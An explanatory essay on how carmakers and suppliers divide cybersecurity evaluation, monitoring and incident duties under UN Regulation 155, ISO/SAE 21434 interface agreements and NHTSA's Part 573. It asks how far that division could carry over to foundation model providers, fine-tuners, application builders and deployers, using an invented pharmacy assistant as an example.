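# Dividing safety duties between foundation model developers and the companies that build on their models

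## Who builds a car and who builds an AI product

Carmakers buy most of their parts from other companies, and a company that sells a chatbot has often rented or downloaded the model that produces the answers. Someone has to test the part or model, monitor it once customers have it, and act when it fails. Carmakers and their suppliers divide that work by regulation and contract, at least for cybersecurity. The companies that make foundation models (AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) and the companies that use them also have to divide it, but they have less experience doing so.

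### Carmaker, tier 1, tier 2

The carmaker, known in the industry as an "OEM" (original equipment manufacturer), sells the finished vehicle and holds its type approval, the permission that an authority must give before a new model goes on sale. According to *Cyber Security and Resilience of smart cars* (2016), a study by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the carmaker's part in physically making the car is mainly assembly. It designs the car, tells its suppliers what each component must do and how safe and secure it must be, and puts together what they deliver. Tier 1 suppliers have contracts with the carmaker itself, while tier 2 suppliers have contracts only with tier 1 suppliers and make such things as plastics, mechanical parts, electronics and software.

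The infotainment unit is the computer behind the dashboard screen that runs the navigation, music and phone calls. In Volkswagen's description of one of its electronics platforms, one central computer does this job, a second handles driver assistance, door locks, seats and lights, and drive and brake control stay in their own units. *Harman's Automotive-Grade Consumer Experience*, a note from the analyst firm ABI Research, explains that a tier 1 supplier traditionally combines hardware and software from tier 2 suppliers into a "silver box" and sells it to the carmaker.

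The box needs software that implements the Bluetooth radio standard to connect to the driver's phone, and its maker can buy that software ready-made. OpenSynergy, for example, sells BlueSDK. The security firm PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in BlueSDK that, used together, could let an attacker within radio range run code on the box. CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* lists Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda among the affected makes, plus a fourth that the researchers did not name.

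OpenSynergy acts as a tier 2 supplier, writing code that other firms put into their products. The heise online article *PerfektBlue* (the researchers' name for the set of flaws) notes that the same software also runs in connected devices other than cars, which the researchers did not examine. In the three-tier model in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), tier 2 firms often sell to several industries, and the car industry's own quality and safety standards apply only from tier 1 upwards.

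The tiers describe who has a contract with whom, but the boundaries between them are not always clear in practice. ENISA notes that companies that make operating systems for multimedia units are nominally tier 2 but often deal directly with the carmaker. It also describes connected units for which a tier 1 supplier makes the hardware and operating system while the carmaker writes the application. ABI Research expects the silver box to matter less as carmakers take over more of the software.

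Carmakers know less about suppliers further down the chain. When the US Commerce Department asked the industry about connected vehicles, many carmakers replied that they do not always know where all their inputs come from, and that checking beyond tiers 1 and 2 is particularly hard. Other respondents said that suppliers can often update the built-in software of their components without going through the carmaker, according to the department's summary in the Federal Register (2024). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that many carmakers also have no control over the chips their tier 1 suppliers choose, and that those suppliers in turn rely on the chip vendor's security features.

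### Model provider, fine-tuner, application builder, deployer

The AI supply chain is younger and less orderly than the car industry's. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents for business relationships around 36 large model makers and found about 9,700 organisations. Coverage is densest around the big model makers because the search started from them. The paper calls a company upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work materially depends on, and calls the recipient downstream. Chip manufacturers are far upstream, and chatbot users are far downstream. Cen and colleagues prefer the word "network" to "chain" because a company can be upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, and because data from users often flows back to improve the model.

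Four roles in this network matter most for safety. The model provider trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. The fine-tuner trains an existing model further on its own examples, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and therefore its behaviour. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) mentions two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. In such arrangements, the provider contributes the model and the computing power, and the fine-tuner contributes data and expertise.

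An application builder can make a product without changing the model's parameters. It writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to databases and tools, adds filters and a user interface, and sells the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished application in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital. One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a chatbot on them.

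The terminology is confusing because writers use the same words for different companies. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, uses one word for both fine-tuners and application builders. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the company in the middle the "deployer" and the company at the end the "user". The EU's AI Act uses another set of terms, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) summarises as model providers, system providers and deployers.

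| Role | BSA | Reed and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | developer | developer | provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Fine-tuner | integrator | deployer | no separate term |
| Application builder | integrator | deployer | provider of an AI system |
| Deployer | deployer | user | deployer |

BSA compares an AI model to an engine and an AI product to the car around it. The analogy works well for describing who sells what to whom, but less well for describing how the parts combine. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) borrow an analogy from earlier work in which some supply chains resemble a salad, from which a cook can pick out one ingredient, while AI supply chains often resemble a blended soup. If the soup tastes off, there may be no reliable way to tell which ingredient caused it, and the fault may lie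 in the combination.

How the model reaches the next company also makes a large difference. In one arrangement, the provider keeps the model on its own servers, and the customer's software sends text there and gets text back through an API (application programming interface). The customer cannot look inside the model. The provider can change the model or cut the customer off, and it can look at the traffic as far as its contracts and the law allow.

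With an open-weight model, by contrast, a company downloads the trained parameters and runs them on machines of its choosing. It can inspect the model, alter it, and keep an old version for as long as it likes. The provider cannot see the traffic and has no practical way to recall the copies.

Open weights make the chain only partly visible. Neumann and Singh point out that a company may have all of a model's parameters and still be unable to see the filters and services that others have wrapped around it. Leaving a provider whose model disappoints can also be hard, because an application that relies on one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

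### Three meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the Bluetooth software in a car has three fair answers, because "responsible" can mean doing a task, answering for it to an authority, or paying for harm.

OpenSynergy wrote the patch for the flaws in BlueSDK and sent it to its customers in September 2024. It was the natural company to do this because it had written the code. But OpenSynergy holds no approval for any car. If an authority wants to know why a car on sale has a security flaw in its Bluetooth connection, it asks the carmaker, which is responsible for the whole vehicle under UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity.

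Volkswagen knew of no attacks that used the flaws. If criminals had used them, the carmaker might have had to call thousands of cars into workshops. The tier 1 supplier could have had to pay for this if it had promised in its contract to cover the cost of defects in its units. In that case the tier 2 supplier would do the work, the carmaker would be accountable for it and the tier 1 supplier would pay. In 2016 ENISA considered the question of who pays unsettled enough to recommend that carmakers, suppliers and insurers clarify who is liable when a security problem arises.

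A company that sells an AI product can satisfy one regulator and still have to answer to another. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that sells hospitals a tool for spotting signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The tool includes another firm's voice recognition model, which transcribes the doctor's spoken comments. In this example, the British medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety. The data protection regulator can request the documents on the models inside the tool, and so can the care regulator when it inspects the hospital.

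### Evaluation, monitoring and incident duties

The tasks fall into three kinds. Evaluation duties cover testing before release. Testing an infotainment unit includes trying to break into it, while testing an AI model or application usually means giving it many questions or jobs and scoring the results. Monitoring duties cover watching behaviour in use, for instance by looking for signs of attack on cars already on the road or by sampling an application's answers to real customers. Incident duties begin when something has gone wrong. Someone has to report the failure to those who need to know, and someone has to repair it, whether by patching the software, adding a filter, training the model further or withdrawing the product.

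Several companies may have to act in turn to fulfil one duty. After OpenSynergy patched the Bluetooth flaws, its customers had to build the patch into the software of their own units, the carmaker had to get the new version to its cars over the air or through a workshop, and the owner usually had to accept the update. CyberScoop reports that some carmakers had still not received the patch in June 2025, about nine months after OpenSynergy sent it out. Carmakers and suppliers try to settle beforehand who does each cybersecurity task, and record this in an interface agreement.

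### What each company cannot see

Dividing these duties would be easier if one company understood the whole product. OpenSynergy knows its own code, but it does not decide how readily a car will pair with a stranger's phone, and the danger from the flaws depends heavily on that. According to heise online, a company could set up BlueSDK so that an attacker needs no pairing at all, but the carmakers had not done so.

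OpenSynergy also has no say in what the infotainment unit connects to. Volkswagen told heise online that an attacker could not reach the steering, engine or brakes from that unit. heise online called this claim questionable, because known attacks on vehicles have often begun with a break-in to the infotainment system. OpenSynergy, which sells the Bluetooth code, cannot settle the dispute because the answer depends on how the car is wired. The carmaker knows the wiring, but it bought the Bluetooth code rather than writing it.

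The AI chain has the same gap. Reed and colleagues write that model providers know the limitations of their models and some of the ways they fail, but do not know how customers will use them. The organisation at the end of the chain understands the use best but may never hear of those limitations. BSA describes nearly the same split, and adds that the company in the middle knows what changes it made but usually cannot directly see the model's early development or later use. BSA's members have an interest in rules that keep each company's duties within its own role, but the trade association and the academics agree on the facts.

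Companies sometimes deliberately keep what they know about risks confidential. Reed and colleagues note that in other cases a supplier doesn't know it has created a risk, or the risk comes from how two companies' parts interact and stays hidden until someone uses the product.

Neumann and Singh illustrate the last possibility with an imagined workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The result is a formal report about ordinary stress. The database and the model did roughly what their makers intended. The classifier may be at fault, but it was working from the messages the application sent it, and its maker may never learn how the classification was used. Brown concludes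 from such chains that downstream companies need information from upstream suppliers and a way to report problems to the supplier who can fix them.

### An invented pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical example, four companies have separate roles. The first hosts a foundation model and sells access to it. The second fine-tunes the model on drug information to make its answers about doses and interactions more reliable. The third connects the fine-tuned model to patients' prescription records, writes its instructions and sells the result as an assistant for pharmacists. The fourth is a pharmacy chain that buys the assistant, and its staff use it to check whether a new prescription conflicts with anything the patient already takes.

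The assistant might wrongly tell a pharmacist that two medicines are safe together. The provider may have updated the underlying model the week before, the fine-tuner's drug data may have been out of date, or the application builder's software may have fetched only half of the patient's record. The pharmacy chain may also have been using the assistant for children when its makers had adults in mind. Each company could show that its own part had passed its own tests. These causes would all look the same to the pharmacist, who is the first to see the wrong answer but has the least means of finding out where it came from.

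Which of the four should have tested for this error before release, which should have been watching for it, and which has to act now that it has happened? How much of the way carmakers and their suppliers divide these duties would work for these four?

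## One company answers for the whole vehicle

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, the carmaker answers to the authorities for the cybersecurity of the whole car. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the EU has since made it compulsory. Before selling a car model, the carmaker has to show an approval authority that it has protected the model against attack, including the parts it bought from other companies.

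Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from Britain's approval authority. Under the regulation, suppliers must do what their contracts with the carmaker require. The agency expects the carmaker to identify which suppliers could introduce a risk into a particular model and to pass security requirements on to them. It advises suppliers to ask the carmakers they sell to for guidance, and warns that the requirements may differ between carmakers.

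### How a carmaker gets its approval

The carmaker needs a certificate for the company and an approval for each type of vehicle. The certificate covers its "cyber security management system", meaning its procedures and responsibilities for dealing with the risk of attack. Under the current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025), the certificate is valid for at most three years. The authority can check the company at any time during that period, and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. A carmaker that loses its certificate may also lose the vehicle approvals that depended on it.

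The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) describes how Italy runs the audit. Two or three officials spend up to six days reading documents and up to five days at the company. They score each requirement 0, 1 or 2. The company passes if its average is at least 1.7, and must make corrections and be audited again if its average is between 1.4 and 1.7. It fails if its average is lower or if it scores zero on any requirement. The authority then returns at least once every twelve months.

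Supplier management is one of the requirements on the Italian list, so a carmaker that scores zero on it fails the whole audit. It comes from paragraph 7.2.2.5 of the regulation, which requires the carmaker to show how it will manage its dependencies on contracted suppliers and service providers, including those for testing, monitoring and responding to attacks.

Once it has the certificate, the carmaker can apply for approval of a particular vehicle type. It has to identify and manage the risks that suppliers bring to that type (paragraph 7.3.2). Its risk assessment must cover the individual parts, how they interact and any outside systems they connect to. If a dashboard unit used bought-in Bluetooth code, for example, the carmaker would have to consider what an attacker could reach after breaking in through the Bluetooth connection.

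The carmaker must also collect and verify information through the supply chain (paragraph 5.1.1), and the authority checks the documents to confirm that it has. Under the Italian criteria, a carmaker that accepts vendors' claims without checking them can fail the testing requirement.

Before approval, the carmaker must test its security measures sufficiently to find out whether they work (paragraph 7.3.6). The authority or a technical service, a body that carries out approval tests, then tests a vehicle of that type, alone or with the carmaker. It checks a sample of the measures, concentrating on the high risks. Italy allows at most two days for repeating tests on the vehicle, so most of the evidence about a car's security comes from the carmaker's own work.

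An authority that has not received enough information to judge the vehicle's security must refuse approval (paragraph 5.1.4), so a carmaker can be refused because its supplier withholds information. Suppliers often have good commercial reasons for keeping a design secret. Paragraph 3.2.2 accommodates this by requiring the carmaker or the supplier to make enough information available for the checks, and the authority to keep it confidential. The wording appears to let a supplier show the authority information that it would not show the carmaker.

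### How a carmaker keeps its approval

The carmaker still has duties after the sale. It must continually monitor for attacks, threats and weaknesses, including in cars already on the road (paragraph 7.2.2.4). It must also be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, within the limits of privacy law. The management system has to cover a vehicle type until the last car of that type is out of use, which can be decades after a supplier stopped making a part for it.

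At least once a year, the carmaker reports the results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirms that its protections still work (paragraph 7.4.1). The authority can order the carmaker to fix any protections that don't work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the carmaker's certificate.

### What counts as evidence about a supplier

UNECE has also published an interpretation document on how authorities should apply the regulation, and the Italian criteria reproduce its guidance. For the company audit, a carmaker can show its supplier contracts, its procedures for exchanging risk information with suppliers, and an explanation of how its risk assessment takes suppliers into account. It can also show certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security management standard, or TISAX, an exchange for information security assessments.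 ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, can serve as the basis for judging all of this evidence. For the approval of a vehicle type, the carmaker can submit the sections of its supplier contracts that cover the regulation's requirements.

A carmaker fails if the relevant contracts contain no cybersecurity requirements. To do well, it needs to understand its supply chain in depth, including subcontractors, and document how it and its suppliers divide responsibility.

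Much of this evidence is indirect. A contract shows what a supplier has promised, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers how an organisation protects its information. Neither would have revealed the four flaws in OpenSynergy's Bluetooth software. The guidance suggests that carmakers consider asking suppliers for tests, in proportion to the risk, but does not require them.

According to the guidance, a carmaker can put requirements on its tier 1 suppliers and make them pass these on to tier 2, but this becomes difficult further down the chain, especially if the requirements are to be legally binding. OpenSynergy, as a tier 2 supplier, is just close enough for the carmaker's requirements to reach it, but a company whose code OpenSynergy had built into its own product might not be.

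### Cars that left the market

According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the rule became compulsory in the EU on 6 July 2022 for new vehicle types and on 7 July 2024 for existing types. Cars built in small series got two more years in each case. The Drive reported that two low-volume Porsches, the Cayman GT4 RS and the Boxster Spyder RS, could stay on sale after sales of the main versions ended.

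The 2024 date was the difficult one for carmakers because it applied to cars whose electronics were older than the rule. Press reports that year named nine models that the rule was supposedly forcing off the European market. S&P Global Mobility, a car industry analysis firm, checked them with its production forecasters in July 2024 and confirmed five: the Porsche Macan (combustion version), Boxster and Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT.

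The confirmed list leaves out two Volkswagens, the Up and the Transporter T6.1 van, although Volkswagen itself blamed the rule. *New EU cybersecurity rules push carmakers to shun old models* (Kaufmann, 2024) reports that Thomas Schäfer, the head of the VW brand, said the company would otherwise have had to fit a completely new electronic architecture, which would have been too expensive. A company spokeswoman added that the van had little time left and that its successors were already on the market. If Volkswagen's explanation is right, the count rises to seven. Mercedes-Benz told Kaufmann that the rule had no effect on its range.

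S&P estimated that adapting an existing car model would easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. That is a small expense for a car that sells in large numbers. S&P expected carmakers to pay it for those cars and to drop models that sold few units or were near the end of production.

Losing EU sales of the combustion Macan hurt Porsche more. Even without the EU market, Porsche delivered 38,961 combustion Macans in 2025, 46% of all the Macans it delivered that year. Porsche's total deliveries fell by 16% in Germany and 13% in the rest of Europe, a combined drop of about 15,400 cars. The company gave supply gaps caused by the EU's cybersecurity rules as one reason, but didn't say how many of the lost sales they explain. According to newmobility.news' *Porsche to build the last ICE Macan at the end of July* (2026), the next combustion model is due in 2028 at the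 earliest.

The withdrawals show that complying with the rule was expensive enough to change what carmakers sell, but they don't show that the cars still on sale are harder to attack.

### The American rule for a part in several makes

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without type approval, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can act when a defect is found. Hogg (2024) reports in *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* that Porsche planned to keep selling the combustion versions of its withdrawn models in North America.

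American law still makes the carmaker responsible for the parts it buys. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), known as Part 573, makes a vehicle manufacturer responsible for any safety-related defect in the vehicle or its original equipment, roughly the parts in it when it reached the dealer. Part 573 covers every kind of safety defect, whereas Regulation 155 deals only with attacks.

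Part 573 also requires some suppliers to report defects themselves. If a defective part went into the vehicles of only one carmaker, a report from either the supplier or the carmaker counts for both. If it went into the vehicles of several, the supplier must report the defect in the part, and each carmaker must report on its own vehicles. Reports are due within five working days after the company or NHTSA decides that the defect is related to safety. The supplier must also name every manufacturer that bought the part to install in new vehicles or equipment.

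NHTSA has read the rule this way for decades. In 1983, Berndt replied to the engine maker Cummins, which had asked about a vehicle with its engine and another company's fan (*FMVSR Interpretation*). In what appears to be the same letter, NHTSA said that the vehicle manufacturer would have to recall and repair a defective fan. The fan's maker would also have to report the defect if it had supplied more than one vehicle manufacturer.

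The supplier has to report, but it does not have to run the recall. It can agree with the carmaker to do so, but *Part IV Navigating NHTSA*, a guide by the law firm Honigman, calls this impractical for ordinary cars. Owners know the carmaker and its dealers, and may ignore a letter from a company they have never heard of.

The extra duty makes sense because a carmaker that finds a bad part usually can't know who else bought it. The supplier does know, and NHTSA can use the supplier's list of buyers to see which other carmakers it should hear from.

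A foundation model that many application builders use is like a part used in several makes of car. A provider that hosts its model knows its direct customers and could give a regulator a similar list. The provider of an open-weight model could not, since anyone may have downloaded a copy. So a rule modelled on Part 573 would work well for hosted models but badly for open-weight ones.

### The argument for a single accountable party

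The argument has three premises:

1. The carmaker sees the whole product, so it can find dangers that no supplier would notice.
2. It can choose its suppliers, so it can make them do their share of the work.
3. An authority can keep it out of the market, so it has a strong reason to do both.

If all three are true, an authority can supervise one company and leave it to supervise the others. This is much less work than supervising every firm that writes code for a car, and no supplier can escape scrutiny by blaming another.

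### Seeing the whole product

The carmaker decides how the parts connect, which is a good reason to hold it accountable for faults that arise between them, as in the Bluetooth case.

The carmaker knows much less about what is inside the parts. According to The Drive, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has said that 150 companies write the software for Ford's vehicles and that their programs "don't talk to each other". The carmaker knows even less about suppliers beyond tier 2. The premise is strong for faults between parts but weak for faults deep inside one.

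The same is true of the hypothetical pharmacy assistant. The company that built the application can discover that its software fetches only half of a patient's record. But if the model learned something false about a drug during training, the company can find out only by asking the right question and noticing that the answer is wrong.

### Choosing suppliers

A carmaker has the most power over a supplier before it signs the contract. Ford had suppliers bid against each other for the modules that control everything from engines to seats, which saved it about $500 per vehicle, according to Green Car Reports. But the suppliers kept control of the software. Ford's CEO, Jim Farley, complained that he has to ask Bosch for permission to change the seat-control code, even though the car has "Ford" on the front.

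Under Regulation 155, a carmaker in this position would have to deal with a serious weakness in the seat software within a reasonable time, yet it might have no right to change the code. Its only protection is a contract that requires the supplier to fix the weakness by a set date. Ford gave up some control for a lower price, but a carmaker that expects to answer for the software may decide that the saving isn't worth it.

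If the supplier is too important to replace and refuses to show its code, the carmaker can still test the finished unit without the code, either by attacking the unit as an outsider would or by feeding it malformed data to see whether it crashes. The carmaker can also design the car so that a break-in to the unit does not give access to important systems, or ask the supplier to show the code to the authority in confidence. If the authority still can't judge the vehicle's security, it must refuse approval, and the carmaker bears the loss even though the supplier caused it.

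I think this is the weakest of the three premises, and it is even weaker for AI. A small firm that builds a pharmacy assistant on a large provider's model will often have to accept the provider's standard terms. It can test the model from outside and put filters around it, much as a carmaker can with a sealed unit. It can also threaten to leave, but the provider may hardly notice losing one customer.

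### Losing the market

The events of 2024 support the third premise. Porsche and Volkswagen took cars off sale in Europe because meeting a deadline would have cost more than they were willing to pay. But these were the companies' own decisions, and several of the models were old or sold in small numbers. It is less clear that an authority would withdraw the approval of a best-selling car that factories and thousands of jobs depend on. Withdrawal would also do little for the owners of cars already on the road, who would still need a repair.

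Most application builders face no comparable threat, because they can sell without anyone's permission. A medical tool may need a regulator's approval, but an ordinary office chatbot usually doesn't. Naming one accountable company would achieve less for products that need no approval, unless the law let an authority stop their sale.

The loss of an approval affects a supplier only through its customers. If a carmaker loses an approval because of a supplier's code, the supplier may lose a contract, but it can still sell the same code to other carmakers, each of which has to assess it separately, possibly against different requirements. This may change, because in September 2026 a UNECE working group on cybersecurity was considering proposals for component approvals under Regulation 155, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). A supplier could then have a part assessed in its own name,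 and an authority might be able to act against the part directly.

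## The agreement that divides the work between carmaker and supplier

Under UN Regulation 155, the carmaker is responsible for the security of the whole car. It divides the security work with its suppliers through interface agreements. Clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets the rules for these agreements.

Clause 7 applies to any customer and supplier, not only to carmakers. A tier 1 supplier to a carmaker, for example, is the customer in its agreement with a tier 2 supplier. SAE International, one of the standard's two publishers, says using the standard is entirely voluntary. The standard also labels each provision as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission, and some well-known parts of the interface agreement are only recommendations.

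### From choosing a supplier to signing

The customer first checks whether a candidate supplier can do the security work, including any work that continues after development. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends that the supplier provide a record of its capability. The record can include evidence that the supplier follows good development practice, monitors for threats and responds to incidents, as well as summaries of earlier security assessments.

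The quality management centre of the German car industry association, VDA, publishes a model for assessing how companies carry out such steps, *Automotive SPICE® for Cybersecurity Process Reference and Assessment Model* (2025). In this model, the customer sets criteria, collects information about candidate suppliers, compares the candidates with the criteria and draws up a shortlist. The criteria can include how well a supplier handled security in earlier projects.

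Wilson (2022) explains in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, an article for the driverless car company Motional, that customers choose a supplier mainly for what its part can do. Security capability rarely decides the choice, so a customer may knowingly pick a supplier that lacks the expertise for the security work. The customer can then give the supplier guidance, recommend an outside firm to help, or pay extra for the missing work.

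Next, the customer sends its candidates a request for quotation. It must include a formal request to conform to the standard, notice that the supplier should expect security responsibilities, and the security goals or requirements for the part. The standard's example is a requirement about message authentication, which lets a part check who sent a message before acting on it. VDA QMC adds a plan for correcting any shortcomings the customer found in its evaluation.

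This step turns a voluntary standard into a commercial condition, because a supplier that wants the order has to accept it. It also lets the supplier price the work. In *The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), Sii Poland, an engineering firm that sells cybersecurity services, advises tier 1 suppliers to settle early who owns each task, so that everyone can budget for work such as outside penetration tests. Suppliers that discover a security task late face extra costs and delays.

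The customer and supplier then draw up the interface agreement. The standard requires the agreement but only recommends settling it before work starts. According to Sii Poland, the negotiation often takes months, so a carmaker in a hurry has a reason to let development begin before the agreement is settled.

Throughout the work, each company must notify the other if a requirement is unclear, impossible to meet or conflicts with another requirement. If they identify a vulnerability that needs managing, they must also agree on what to do and who will do it.

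### What the agreement contains

The agreement covers seven things:

- **Contacts:** the people at each company who deal with cybersecurity. The contacts for an incident are often different from those for normal development.
- **Tasks:** what each company will do, both during development and after the car goes on sale.
- **Tailoring:** any tasks that the companies agree to leave out or do differently, with the reasons.
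- **Work products:** the documents that result from the tasks and that the companies will share, such as a test report.
- **Information to be shared:** for example, how the companies tell each other about vulnerabilities and about changes to the part.
- **Milestones:** when each task has to be complete.
- **End of support:** when the supplier's cybersecurity support for the part ends.

Wilson describes the last item as the period for which the agreement applies. The standard's wording is more specific, which matters to a carmaker because a contract can remain in force, for instance to protect trade secrets, long after the supplier has stopped fixing security flaws.

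Sii Poland recommends a separate agreement for each pair of companies. A project with one carmaker, one tier 1 supplier and two tier 2 suppliers would have three agreements, all involving the tier 1 supplier. This makes each document clearer, but the carmaker will hold the tier 1 supplier accountable even for tasks that belong to a tier 2 supplier.

The four companies behind the hypothetical pharmacy assistant would also need three agreements. The pharmacy chain would have an agreement with the application builder but none with the model provider. To reach the provider, the chain's report of a wrong answer would have to go through the application builder and then the fine-tuner, and either company might decide it wasn't worth passing on.

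According to VDA QMC, no interface agreement is necessary for software that comes without support, such as free and open-source code. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that builds ready-made software into its product must collect the security documents that exist and do any missing work itself. A company that downloads an open-weight model without a support contract is in much the same position.

### The forerunner in functional safety

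The interface agreement has a forerunner in the development interface agreement, a document described in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, which deals with dangerous malfunctions rather than attacks. Part 8 of the standard covers the division of work under the heading "Interfaces within distributed developments" (ISO, 2018).

Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), from Ford, a consultancy and the University of Duisburg-Essen, describe how the agreement works in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*. The carmaker and supplier record who is responsible for each document, when they will exchange it, and whether the other company will get a short version, get the full version or only view it on site. They also agree how closely the carmaker will review each document, from a spot check to formal approval.

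Their example is a driver assistance system that combines a camera, a radar, the brakes and the engine. Several suppliers build these parts, each on its own schedule. One company often can't finish a document until another company has finished a different one, so a delay at one supplier can hold up the rest.

The cybersecurity agreement kept most of this design, but it has to focus more on the years after the sale, because an attacker may find a new way into a part that hasn't changed since it left the factory.

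### An infotainment unit in the VDA matrix

The standard recommends, but does not require, that the companies put their responsibilities in a matrix. VDA has published one in *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), whose version 1.0 is dated July 2022. VDA represents more than 675 companies, including carmakers and suppliers, so the matrix doesn't just reflect what carmakers want.

The matrix has 42 rows, one for each work product. A company can be responsible for the work, approve the other company's result, support the other company, or receive information about progress. Approval here means accepting a document from a business partner, and it doesn't change which company has to answer to the authorities.

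Of the 42 work products, the supplier alone is responsible for 16, the customer alone for 9, and both for the remaining 17.

VDA wrote the matrix for any part. For an infotainment unit that a carmaker buys from a tier 1 supplier, the main rows would work as follows:

| Task | Responsible | How the work divides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Both | The carmaker owns the analysis, and the supplier checks it |
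| Security specification of the unit | Supplier | The supplier writes it and should share it in full |
| Testing the unit | Supplier | The supplier tests only the unit it delivers |
| Validating the security goals | Carmaker | The carmaker may also run its own penetration test |
| Choosing sources to monitor | Both | Each company chooses sources |
| Triage of security events | Both | The matrix gives no division |
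| Incident response plan | Supplier | The matrix gives no further detail |
| Procedures for ending support | Both | Each tells the other if it becomes less able to give support |

The threat analysis, which the car industry calls a "TARA", comes first because the later work depends on it. The carmaker asks what harm an attacker could do to people on the road and what the attacker would have to compromise to do it. In one of the standard's examples, an infotainment system stores the customer's personal preferences, and the harm is that someone discloses them without consent.

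The carmaker rates the harm an attack could cause, from negligible to severe, in four categories: safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy. It then works out the paths an attacker could take and rates how easy each would be. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 (minimal) to 5. For each threat, the carmaker decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with another company or accept it.

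The carmaker gets this task because an attack can pass through several of the car's units. In another of the standard's examples, an attacker breaks into a car's communications unit over the mobile network, moves on to the gateway that connects the car's internal networks, and sends false braking signals. The infotainment supplier can't tell whether a similar path leads out of its own unit, because it doesn't know how the carmaker has wired the car.

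The supplier checks the carmaker's security goals and requirements against its own threat analysis of the unit, which it made without knowing the particular car (an "out-of-context" analysis). If its analysis included an attack through a service port, for example, and the carmaker's did not, the supplier could point out the omission. It can notice a missing threat to its own unit this way, but not a mistake about the rest of the car.

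Tier 2 suppliers usually do no threat analysis, according to Sii Poland. They mainly build the protections their customers ask for. The maker of the Bluetooth software inside the unit would therefore depend on two other companies to identify the right threats.

### Testing the unit and validating the car

The carmaker and supplier divide testing based on the distinction between verification and validation in ISO/SAE 21434. Verification confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that the security goals are adequate and that the product achieves them.

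A requirement for an infotainment unit might be that it rejects any software update without a valid digital signature. The supplier can verify this on a workbench by trying to install unsigned updates. A security goal might be that nobody can interfere with the brakes through the infotainment unit, and validating that requires the car. Volkswagen and heise online disagreed over a question of this sort in the case of the Bluetooth flaws.

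VDA suggests what the supplier's test reports might contain: tests of the requirements, fuzz tests (which feed the unit malformed data), penetration tests (which imitate real attacks), a report on vulnerabilities, and information about the unit's hardware and software components. The carmaker can pay for any additional tests it needs.

Penetration testing belongs to both the supplier's work and the carmaker's. VDA lists it among the supplier's tests of the unit, and VDA QMC lists it as a typical way to validate the integrated system. Both make sense, because a bench test can show how an attacker gets into the unit, while a test on the car can show where the attacker can go from there.

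A part can pass every test and still be unsafe if the carmaker gave the supplier the wrong requirements. Validation therefore has to include checking whether the goals were adequate. A carmaker that only collected its suppliers' test reports would never check this.

The companies building the pharmacy assistant need to divide the work in the same way. The fine-tuner can test whether its model correctly identifies which medicines are dangerous together. The application builder has to test whether the finished assistant gives a safe answer when the software fetches only half of a patient's record, since the fine-tuner may not know how the records reach the model.

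### Summaries and inspections

Suppliers have to show their customers enough to be believed without giving away their designs. For 34 of the 42 work products, VDA recommends "short as deliverable and full at location", which means the company that did the work hands over a summary and lets the other company read the full document on its premises.

The carmaker and supplier share two documents in full, the interface agreement and the part's security specification, though VDA concedes that technical restrictions might make the specification hard to share. For three other documents, including the vulnerability analysis, VDA recommends sharing only a summary. It gives no rule for three of the monitoring rows, which cover the choice of sources, the criteria for reacting to information, and the resulting security events.

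The rule helps because a supplier may sell similar units to competing carmakers and would not want all of them to have its design documents. An attacker who obtained a full report on a unit's weaknesses could also use it. Wilson names protecting each company's intellectual property as one of the three goals of an interface agreement, along with sharing information and settling the security tasks.

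The carmaker can keep the summaries as evidence for its approval and send an engineer to check any that look doubtful.

But the supplier writes the summary. If the summary leaves out a failed test, the carmaker will find out only by visiting the supplier and reading the right document. A visiting engineer can't search that document again six months later, when someone publishes a new kind of attack, and can't easily compare it with documents at another supplier's premises.

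During the visit, the carmaker also mainly reads documents. The matrix has a row for the coding guidelines but none for the source code. A test report lists the tests the supplier says it ran and their results, and the carmaker would have to repeat some of the tests to confirm them. The documents on the Bluetooth software may not be there, because the same rule lets the tier 2 supplier keep them on its own premises, and the carmaker has no agreement with that company.

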